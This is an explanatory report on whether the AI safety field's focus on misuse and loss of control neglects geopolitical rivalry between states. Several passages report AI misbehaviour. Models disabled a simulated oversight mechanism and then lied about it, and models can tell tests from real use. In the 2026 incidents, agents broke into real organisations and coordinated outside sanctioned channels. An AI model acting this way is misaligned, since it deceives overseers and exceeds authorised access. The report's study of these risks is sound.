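# The AI safety community's focus on misuse and loss of control, and the charge that it neglects geopolitics

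## The two communities and the risks they study

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, laboratory teams, institutes, advocates and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its best-known work concerns people who use AI to do harm and AI systems that escape human control. Critics object that this focus leaves out rivalry between states. Governments competing for power may decide how fast and how carefully AI is developed, and their competition could end in war even if nobody misuses AI and every system works as intended. Some of these critics come from the national-security community, which consists of the officials, military officers, intelligence staff, defence analysts and think tanks concerned with protecting a state from threats. Others work on AI safety themselves. Still other critics make the opposite charge, that safety advocates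 have adopted the language of rivalry far too readily.

### Who belongs to each community

AI safety took shape as a field in the mid-2010s. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces its first concern, alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this concern into research problems that engineers could start working on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the 2016 paper's five problems, none of which involves a foreign government or even an attacker: unwanted side effects, "reward hacking" (a system scores well through a loophole without doing the task), supervision that keeps up with the system, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in conditions that differ from training.

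The community now includes Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and safety teams inside companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many of its members study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and found close networks with their own jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a hostile account, adds that the field grew up mainly outside universities and that its funding networks overlap. Many of the 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to such standard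 views than expected.

The national-security community includes RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US armed forces; the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its work spans many subjects. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, covers military uses of AI, cybersecurity, intelligence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

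People in the two communities tend to have different training. Most safety researchers come from machine learning and a few from philosophy, while national-security staff more often have a background in the armed forces, intelligence, law or political science.

The two communities also have different funders. Much of the safety field's support has come from philanthropists close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. VentureBeat reported that technology billionaires fund the movement heavily and that it treats preventing an AI catastrophe as a top priority. Governments pay for most national-security work. A split between safety and security has also appeared within public research funding. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the US National Science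 Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA ran a separate programme on that subject.

The two communities differ most visibly in how secretive they are. Safety researchers like to publish, often on a public forum before submitting to a journal, though the AI companies that employ some of them keep much more private. National-security staff can read what safety researchers publish, but they often work with classified material that safety researchers cannot see, so an outsider may well underestimate how much thought they have given to AI. RAND is somewhere in between. Jim Mitre, who directs its work on global and emerging risks, told the US Senate in 2025 that its policy is to publish openly and disclose its funding.

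Physicists argued about whether to keep their research secret long before AI researchers did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, retells the dispute in his essay series Situational Awareness. Edward Teller and his colleagues wanted to continue research on nuclear fission but withhold the results, for fear that the Nazis would use them to build a bomb first. Niels Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner sides with Teller and wants the secrets of the leading AI laboratories protected as bomber designs are.

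Each community has expertise that the other lacks. CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI sits in a handful of companies while the government tries to catch up, and that the private sector lacks national-security expertise. There is some exchange between the two communities, though. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with guidance from over 100 experts, lists RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace among its reviewers. OpenAI hosts a paper on AI and international security that raises the concern that no existing institution could cope with a century's worth of military science every decade.

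### The terms

Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately causes with an AI system, such as blackmail using threats written by a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues call this malicious use. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) also applies the word "misuse" to a person who relies on a model's mistaken medical advice. In the dispute over geopolitics, the word refers only to deliberate harm.

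Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A clear example would be a system that copies itself to servers around the world and defeats every attempt to shut it down. Researchers have seen parts of this behavior in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after a researcher told them to reach a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about what they had done.

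It is less clear where loss of control begins. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner called the term "poorly defined to date", since a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails is technically already out of control. Apollo Research has proposed three grades. "Deviation" causes harm without national consequences, "bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They also distinguish an active form, in which systems undermine their overseers, from a passive one, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control.

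Structural risk arises when AI changes the incentives of competitors, or when competition changes how AI is built. It requires no misuse or malfunction. For example, two nuclear powers might each hand more of their early-warning analysis to AI because each fears that the other will react faster. In the next crisis, leaders on both sides would have less time to think, and one of them might fire even though the software worked and nobody misused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which GovAI also publishes, is the best-known statement of the idea. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks as one of four areas of risk, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes.

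The related term "systemic risk" causes confusion because its meaning varies. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations or society, and their chapters under that heading cover jobs and human autonomy. In the European Union's AI Act, it means risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

Geopolitical competition is rivalry between states for power, security and influence, in this report mainly between the United States and China. For example, a government might restrict the sale of advanced chips to a rival to stay ahead of it in AI. Middle powers, such as Canada or France, have real influence but no leading frontier AI industry, and must adapt to what the leading countries do.

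Two mechanisms can make this competition dangerous. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to defend itself make others less secure and provoke them to respond. For example, a state may build AI tools to find holes in its own networks, and its neighbour may then build some too because it knows the same tools can find holes in anyone's networks. Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers or states to trade caution for speed, as when a company cuts its testing short because a rival is about to launch. Either mechanism can occur without the other. States may arm out of fear even when nobody gains by finishing first, and companies may race for customers without fearing attack. The worry with AI is that fear and the hope of a prize will both drive the competition.

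The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, set the threshold at human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, and concede that it may be unknowable. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) illustrated why states care by asking US senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best one per cent of humans. Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. The pursuit of AGI alone may cause trouble. In a talk of the same title, which the research firm NSI summarised in June 2025, Mitre warned of an arms race in which nations rush to be first and miscalculate.

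### Safety and security

In engineering, safety means protection from unintended harm and security means protection from an adversary. English speakers make the same distinction when they talk about aviation safety and airport security.

Lin and colleagues explain it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the text, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the computation to see whether the numbers match. The checksum doesn't help if Eve alters the message on its way, because she can compute a new one for her version. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key that only she and Bob know.

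An adversary also changes how one reasons about risk. Engineers who deal with accidents can often estimate from past data how frequently a fault will occur. Qi and colleagues observe that a failure that would happen by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker can trigger it. Security specialists therefore plan for the worst case, and defence planners do similarly. But protecting a computer system is a different job from protecting a country, and using the word "security" for both obscures the difference.

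Writers on AI distinguish safety from security in different ways. Lin and colleagues distinguish them by whether someone intends the harm. Qi and colleagues look at the direction of the harm, so that safety concerns what a system does to the outside world and security concerns what outsiders do to the system. If a terrorist gets help with a weapon from a model that has no guardrails, the misuse is a security matter under the first definition, because somebody intends the harm, but a safety matter under the second, because nobody has attacked the model and the harm flows outward from it. Bengio and colleagues also include malicious misuse in their definition of an AI system's safety. A critic who complains that "AI safety" ignores adversaries may simply be using the narrower definition of safety, as Lin and colleagues do.

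Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, in discussions of AI as elsewhere. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, notes this in passing in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment on Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. This is awkward for diplomacy, because a translator of a Chinese document on AI *anquan* has to choose one of the English words, and someone who reads only the translation cannot tell whether the writer meant accidents, attackers, or both.

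### Three versions of the criticism

The complaint about geopolitics comes in three versions, which are easy to run together.

One charge is that the field neglects geopolitics by studying too little of it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made this charge politely in 2019, when they credited analysts with good work on misuse and accidents and asked them to look at risks that fit neither heading, such as AI's effects on nuclear deterrence. Because the charge is about quantity, one can test it roughly by counting papers, posts and grants.

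Another version of the charge is that the field studies geopolitics but makes the wrong assumptions, for instance about what a rival would do with shared research. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, address rivalry directly. They acknowledge that some people see cooperation on AI as an unacceptable risk to national security, but argue that the danger depends on the area of research. Counting papers can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on how states behave and what each kind of research gives away.

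The last charge is that the field has joined the rivalry it should oppose. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, comes close to making it in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). The institute argues that an unsubstantiated story about an arms race and speculative fears of human extinction serve to justify a faster rollout of military AI that falls short of the standards long applied to nuclear systems. On this view, safety advocates help to justify that rollout.

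An answer to one of these charges may not answer another. Many safety papers on chip export controls would go a long way toward refuting the charge of neglect, but would leave open whether their authors understood China. Somebody who thinks the field has joined the race would see the papers as evidence that it has. One person cannot easily both ignore the rivalry and promote it, but a community can, since it may contain alignment researchers who never think about China as well as advocates who talk about little else.

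### A stolen model

Suppose a state's intelligence service breaks into an AI company and copies a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. The service retrains the copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests, runs it on its own computers, and uses it to attack a rival state's electricity grid.

This is an ordinary security failure. Lin and colleagues analyse such failures in terms of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. Here the asset is the weights, the adversary is the intelligence service, and the vulnerability is whatever weakness let the service in, perhaps a careless contractor. It is also misuse, because the service deliberately causes harm with an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, according to AI companies' own analyses, groups associated with states were already using AI tools in cyber operations.

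The theft is also part of geopolitical competition, which supplies the motive. Aschenbrenner expected theft on such a scale that, as he put it, the leading Chinese AGI laboratories would be in San Francisco and London. The victim's reaction could add a structural risk. If the attacked state locks down its laboratories and speeds up its military programme, the state that stole the model may read this as preparation for a strike and speed up in turn. If the stolen model acts so independently that its new owners cannot stop it, the theft also leads to a loss of control.

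The label matters because it affects which remedy people choose. A safety team might train the model to refuse requests for cyberattacks, which achieves little against a thief who can retrain it. Security engineers would guard the weights more closely. A defence ministry would think about deterrence, including how it might retaliate against the thief's own power grid.

The label also affects any attempt to measure the field's attention to geopolitics. A paper on protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services could be classified as security, which would make the neglect of state rivalry look worse, or as geopolitics, which would make it evidence that safety researchers have considered rival states all along.

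## How far the field concentrates on misuse and loss of control, and why

AI companies focus mainly on misuse and loss of control, as do the documents that governments and laboratories consult most. This is not a good description of the field's governance researchers, some of whom have written about great-power rivalry since at least 2018. It is hard to say which group better represents the field, because nobody seems to have published a good count of its geopolitical work.

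### How leading documents divide the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is the nearest thing to an official list of AI risks. It sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The chapter on risks has eight sections, on crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs, and human autonomy. No heading mentions war, the balance of power or a race. According to the table of contents, the four sections on malicious use fill 26 of the chapter's 51 pages and loss of control fills another eight, which together make up two-thirds of the chapter. Page counts are a crude measure, since the section on cyberattacks, for example, also covers attackers who work for states.

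Rivalry between states comes up in the next chapter, on managing risks, as part of one of ten challenges. Bengio and colleagues treat competition there as a market failure. They extend the point from companies to governments, which may hesitate to slow their own developers if they regard AI as strategically important and think other countries won't slow theirs. Racing is therefore a reason the eight risks are hard to manage, rather than a ninth risk. Bengio and colleagues also discuss international coordination, noting that it takes time and limits sovereignty, but they leave open where countries need it.

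The same chapter reports that 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2 per cent from China. Bengio and colleagues use these figures to show how much of the world depends on a few models, so that a single fault could spread widely. A strategist would instead read them as a measure of which country is ahead.

The mandate explains some of this. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where their declaration named misuse, control and cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope further by dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The expert panel that reviewed the drafts had nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations, including China, India, Japan and Ukraine. A chapter on which states might attack which would be awkward to put before such a panel, and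 that may also be part of the reason.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's researchers concentrate on misuse and misalignment and explicitly put mistakes and structural risks out of scope. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, should make severe accidents unlikely. They see structural risks as a much bigger category in which each problem often needs its own approach. A developer also has little power over these risks, because the remedies tend to be new norms or institutions. The researchers add that better alignment techniques would at least help whoever tries to implement those remedies.

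The researchers say very little about relations between states. Among their examples of structural risk, one sentence covers the global level, where they say AI could upset the balance between attack and defence, for instance by making deniable attacks easier. They mention military AI under mistakes, as one of two settings in which an AI error could plausibly cause severe harm, because competitive pressure may lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. One remedy they offer is to keep AI out of such settings, and they cite the agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Only governments can take that measure, and it belongs to an area that the researchers don't pursue.

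The definitions matter as much as the exclusions. In Google DeepMind's scheme, a user misuses a system by causing harm against the developer's intent. A defence ministry that buys a model to select targets, with the developer's agreement, therefore doesn't misuse it, whatever harm results. If the model also does what its developer intended and makes no errors, the harm is neither misalignment nor a mistake. It may count as structural, which is out of scope, or it may fit none of the four areas, which the researchers say are not exhaustive. The researchers also count military and intelligence forces among the institutions that protect society from severe harm, but a defence analyst who agreed about his own country's forces would still worry that other countries' forces could cause such harm.

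Other writers divide the risks in much the same way. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, surveys earlier taxonomies and judges their coverage "fairly subjective". The survey starts with seven broad overviews, including Google DeepMind's paper. Five have a heading for misuse or bad actors, six have one for misalignment, malfunctions, rogue AI or loss of control, and only one has a heading for an AI race. Most of the others include a category such as "systemic" or "societal" risk, which could cover rivalry between states but doesn't have to.

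### What companies test for

Company safety frameworks are better evidence of priorities than a taxonomy is, because they commit companies to act, at least on paper. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Under a typical framework, the company tests a new model for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen. If the model reaches a set threshold on the test, the company adds safeguards, restricts who can use the model, or guards its weights more closely.

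Chin reports that frontier companies typically assess abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a sudden loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' area of consensus in nearly the same terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models adds harmful manipulation. Chin includes geopolitical risk in a list of six catastrophic risks, but on different grounds from the three that companies test for. It combines features that the others lack, and people increasingly regard it as credible.

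The leading companies' safety frameworks follow this pattern. Google DeepMind's researchers say their framework checks whether a model can cause harm and, if it can, calls for security and deployment measures. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and, Axios reported, limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Thresholds like these measure a model's abilities, so they cannot detect an AI race or a shift in power.

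Competition also appears in Anthropic's policy, as a reason to relax a safeguard. Semafor reported that when the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Protecting model weights is probably the measure in company frameworks that comes closest to geopolitics, since foreign intelligence services are among the likely thieves.

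### What people have counted

Counts of papers, staff and grants would be better evidence of the field's focus than chapter headings, but the available numbers measure other things. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, estimated in 2023 that about 2 per cent of papers at leading machine-learning conferences were relevant to safety. The estimate doesn't show how those papers divide among topics such as bioweapons, deceptive models and war.

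Information about money and careers is no better. In online debates, people in the field have guessed that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, spends about as much on governance and outreach as on technical research. They made a similar guess about 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, but admitted that they did not know the ratios in either case. Even a firm figure would not show how much attention geopolitics gets, because "governance" includes liability law and auditing as well as relations between Washington and Beijing.

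No good count of the field's geopolitical work seems to exist. Anyone who made one would have to decide whether to include borderline cases, such as the theft of a model, and that choice could determine the result.

Surveys of opinion offer weaker evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants rate risks, read one another's comments and may then change their scores. On competitive dynamics, one participant revised the scores after concluding that quite severe harms can start with competition, through cut corners and pressure to release models early, and added that competitive pressure might worsen geopolitical tension, "or vice versa". Another was "less certain about the situation at the international level". Experts evidently take competition seriously when asked to rate it, but the two comments put more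 emphasis on companies than on states.

### Why the focus fell on these two dangers

One reason for this focus is the researchers' background in machine learning, since people tend to work on what they are good at. Some technical researchers think governance is more urgent and give most of their donations to it, but continue with technical work because they can contribute more there.

Another reason is that misuse and misalignment are easier to test. Chin describes an AI-assisted biological attack as a linear risk, in which somebody intends harm, a capable model helps, and each step leads to the next. A researcher can isolate the step at which the model helps and measure how much it contributes. Risks that work through feedback loops and cascades, which people often call structural, have no such step. Researchers cannot repeat a crisis between nuclear powers with and without AI to compare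 the outcomes.

Misalignment is especially convenient to study because engineers can do it in-house. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that misalignment is a property of the model itself, so researchers can assess it for a given input by examining only the model. To assess misuse, mistakes and structural risks, they have to look at the setting in which people use the system.

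The tests are less reliable than this suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also warn that good test scores often fail to predict what happens in real use. The field has better measurements of misuse and misalignment than of rivalry, but its measurements of rivalry are poor.

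A laboratory can also act on these dangers by itself. It can retrain a model, monitor its users, or shut out a suspicious customer, but it cannot sign a treaty. Google DeepMind's researchers favour measures that they could quickly add to existing training methods, and they think it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Negotiations between governments may take longer than that.

This is a good explanation of what an engineering team does, but a weaker excuse for a funder, who can pay a China specialist as easily as a programmer. Each company also decides how fast to train and release its models, which helps set the pace that the others feel obliged to match.

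Many researchers also believe that somebody must solve the control problem no matter who leads. If nobody can steer a very capable system, an American laboratory that builds one first is no better off than a Chinese one would be. Barnett and Scher (2025) take this view in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations. They compare several courses that AI development might take. By their own judgement, the risk of losing control is high if the US government races for dominance, the same rating they give to continued light regulation of private companies. They consider loss of control the default outcome of building systems much more capable than people. Someone who expects control to be easy has less reason to accept the argument.

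Even if the argument for prioritizing control is right, it shows only that control is necessary. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, confirm that both leading companies and academic safety researchers see alignment as a leading approach to making AI safe. They agree that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic. But a system that reliably does what people want will also obey people with terrible aims, and they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment need not have this effect in principle, but that good governance seems essential to prevent such a catastrophe. Their argument concerns human misuse in general, but it also applies to states. Armies prefer weapons that reliably obey them, so success in alignment could make it matter more who leads in AI.

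Events in 2026 partly vindicated the technical researchers. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence predating December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

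Neither case seems to meet the severe definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use. Still, agents reached real systems without authorisation, and this required no malicious user or hostile state. The years people had spent on monitoring and containment were therefore worthwhile. But the incidents are poor evidence about how the field should divide its effort, because it can still devote too large a share to a real danger.

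### The work on rivalry

Geopolitics entered the field's research plans early. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, published a research agenda for AI governance that gave a large place to international politics, including shifts in national power, strategic instability and race dynamics. The agenda is one of the field's founding documents on governance.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 overview of catastrophic risks is the clearest exception among the taxonomies. It lists AI races as one of four sources of risk, alongside malicious use, organisational failures and rogue AI, and covers both military and corporate competition. It also describes how these risks can worsen one another. A company in a hurry may spend less on information security, so that its model leaks to someone who wants to do harm. An arms race may lead to the deployment of more autonomous weapons, so that a later loss of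 control would kill more people. AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely. The proposed remedies include safety regulation and cooperation between nations.

Barnett and Scher go further and list war between great powers as one of four core risks, alongside loss of control, misuse and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate the danger of war as high if the United States races for dominance, and equally high if states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Their roughly 400 research questions, addressed partly to the US national-security community, include what could reduce racing between nations and how to measure the American lead. Their institute began with technical research on alignment but turned towards policy and public communication from mid-2023, changing its staffing as well as its stated priorities.

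Technical researchers reply that they constantly discuss AI races and governance, and that hardly anyone respected in the field believes alignment alone would make AI safe. They also suspect that the criticism is circular. A critic who defines the safety community as the people who study deception and the inner workings of models will find that its members study those things, because the definition excludes people who work on treaties and chip controls.

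Defenders of this focus compare AI safety work to research on dangerous viruses. Some people design secure laboratories, while others campaign to make scientists use them or argue that certain experiments should not happen. Someone who designs laboratories doesn't neglect the campaign merely by leaving it to others. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it assumes that enough people have joined the campaign.

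### Whether discussing a risk amounts to working on it

The critics' best answer is that mentioning geopolitics takes little effort. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example, Google DeepMind's researchers warn of a race to the bottom on safety, call technical solutions only half of the picture, and hope that their paper will help to build agreement on standards. They do much more on misuse, describing how to model the attackers, test for dangerous abilities, add safeguards, and have a separate team try to break them.

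One practical way to tell whether people are working on a danger is to ask what they would do differently if it grew. If a new model turns out to be much better at designing pathogens, a company with a threshold for that ability has to respond. If relations between Washington and Beijing get worse, tests of the abilities that Chin describes companies assessing will give the same results as before. By this standard, a researcher who talks about AI races every day is not working on geopolitics if their project would stay the same whatever China did.

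The test is too strict for a young subject. Alignment was a list of unsolved problems in 2016, and writing the list was useful. Barnett and Scher can say the same of their questions, many of which they describe as one or two steps short of a well-defined project. They expect to make progress on only a small subset themselves. Their priorities also lean towards preventing loss of control. They want governments to build the capacity for a coordinated halt to frontier AI. They say they chose that focus because a halt is the best way to reduce the risk of losing control, with avoiding war as an additional benefit.

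Dafoe's career shows why it is hard to settle the matter by looking at individuals. He helped write the 2018 agenda and the 2019 essay on structural risk, but he also co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper that cites this essay and puts structural risk out of scope. These positions need not contradict each other, because a company's technical researchers can reasonably leave diplomacy to people who are better at it, provided that those people exist and have the money to do the work.

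## Harm without a misuser or a malfunction

Dafoe wrote the 2019 essay on structural risk with Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale. The essay is short and contains no data, so its case depends on a few premises and on how well the examples support them.

### The argument

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that after something goes wrong, people who think in terms of misuse look for whoever misused the technology, while those who think in terms of accidents look for the system that behaved in a way nobody intended. Both groups focus on the last step in a chain of causes and tend to choose remedies that act on that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for those responsible.

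The chain of causes leading to harm is often much longer, because technology can change what people stand to gain or lose long before anyone makes the fatal decision. A new weapon may, for instance, make a defensive move look like an attack, or coming second look like losing everything.

The argument depends most on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that in many situations, the risk would stay almost the same even if one person had better motives or took more care. They compare this to an avalanche. If a slope is steep enough, something will eventually set off the snow, so it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

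They conclude that policy must also use shared norms and institutions to change many people's incentives at once. They also want historians and social scientists to join the engineers, since many in those fields study how wars and other disasters happen without anyone wanting them.

The conclusion goes a little further than the premises, because incentives may cause a risk even if nobody can change them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge this, saying that a new international norm needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring, and the political means to punish violators. As evidence that rivals can sometimes establish such norms, they cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

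### Railways, missiles and an emergency brake

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's oldest case is the outbreak of the First World War. On a prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause and spread the war. Armies relied on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and one that waited for diplomacy risked facing an enemy who was already in position. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates how a technology could push defensive governments into war but does not establish that the railways did so.

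Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example involving AI concerns nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers deter one another because each could still retaliate after an attack. That ability depends partly on submarines and missiles that an enemy cannot find. AI might find them by collecting and processing far more data than human analysts can. A state that feared for its forces would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. This fear alone could lead to war, without anyone having located a submarine or used an AI weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

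In the third case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in early 2018 after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of such vehicles, which would have made the crash a plain malfunction. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the collision. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on governing autonomous vehicles, puts the time available at six seconds. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

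This case is better documented than the other two, but it fits the argument less well than the avalanche does, because one manager who insisted on keeping the brake could have prevented the death. Uber's next team and every other company with a car to demonstrate would still have faced the same pressure.

Within a country, regulators can relieve such pressure by setting rules for every manufacturer, and courts can relieve it by holding all of them liable. *Fast or Accurate?* credits manufacturers' legal duty of care with encouraging seat belts and safer glass. No regulator or court has comparable authority over states, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider the international problem harder.

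### The security dilemma

Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, thought the United States would take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". A Russian or Chinese official could sincerely say the same. But neither side can easily see how much autonomy the other has written into its software, so each may act on suspicion, and its precautions will seem to confirm the other's fears. Both could end up with accident-prone weapons, even though neither wanted to build them first.

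Computer networks create a similar dilemma. A state that wants warning of a cyberattack has reason to break into its rival's networks beforehand, and a rival that discovers the intrusion cannot tell whether it is meant for surveillance or sabotage. Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders, which would increase the pressure to break in early and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

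If AI helps defenders more than attackers, for example by fixing security holes before anyone can exploit them, states will have less to fear from one another. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) cites one scholar who thinks cyber technology favours attack and another who thinks it favours defence. It also cites a model in which the balance moves one way and then back as investment grows.

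*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that standard investment theory's advice to delay an irreversible decision that could go badly wrong fails in a race to AGI. A catastrophe would strike both sides whoever caused it, so it does not affect a state's choice between moving first and letting its rival move first, which leaves the fear of coming second to drive the decision.

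This reasoning works only if the rival will go ahead regardless. If one side's restraint makes the other less likely to go ahead, catastrophe is no longer equally likely whether that side races or holds back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

National-security specialists have also studied this question. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how the pursuit of AGI might cause instability. Its editors expect the race between the United States and China to intensify, though it is disputed whether the two countries are really racing.

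### Whether structural risk is a category

Krueger (2023) asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety researchers, to stop dividing existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, he argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when developers simply failed to take an obvious danger seriously. He also argued that "misuse" suggests someone wanted the disaster, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects most of the risk to come from ordinary selfishness, as with climate change, because people will accept some danger to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

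Several readers thought Krueger had misjudged what "accident" and "structural" imply. John Wentworth replied that, to him, "accident" already suggests a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but he still worried that talk of accidents would make people think developers only needed to be more careful.

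Steven Byrnes, one of Krueger's critics, wanted to keep a distinction between what an AI's designers intended and what they did not. When he warns newcomers that AI might kill everyone, many assume that somebody would have to want this, even after he corrects them repeatedly. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything, and gave a geopolitical example. Suppose two countries go to war with AGIs on both sides, each AGI tries to win as its generals asked, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Byrnes would not call this an accident, since the systems pursued the aims they were given, and he would not necessarily call it misuse either. His example illustrates harm outside those two categories more clearly than Uber's brake does.

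Whittlestone and a co-author raise a different problem in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They broadly agree with Zwetsloot and Dafoe but deny that structural risks form a fixed category. They see structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes, but the engineers also showed some incompetence. One could still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague.

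In a later comment, one of the two went further and said that the idea mostly adds unnecessary abstraction. On this view, things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often all three, and nobody can say how large a part incentives must play before the harm counts as structural.

This objection weakens the common complaint that the safety field spends proportionately too little on structural risk. If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, so the field's spending can't be compared with that proportion. Whittlestone and her co-author suggest two other questions, which critics can still put to a funder: how much do incentives contribute to a particular danger, and how much would changing them reduce it, compared with doing something else?

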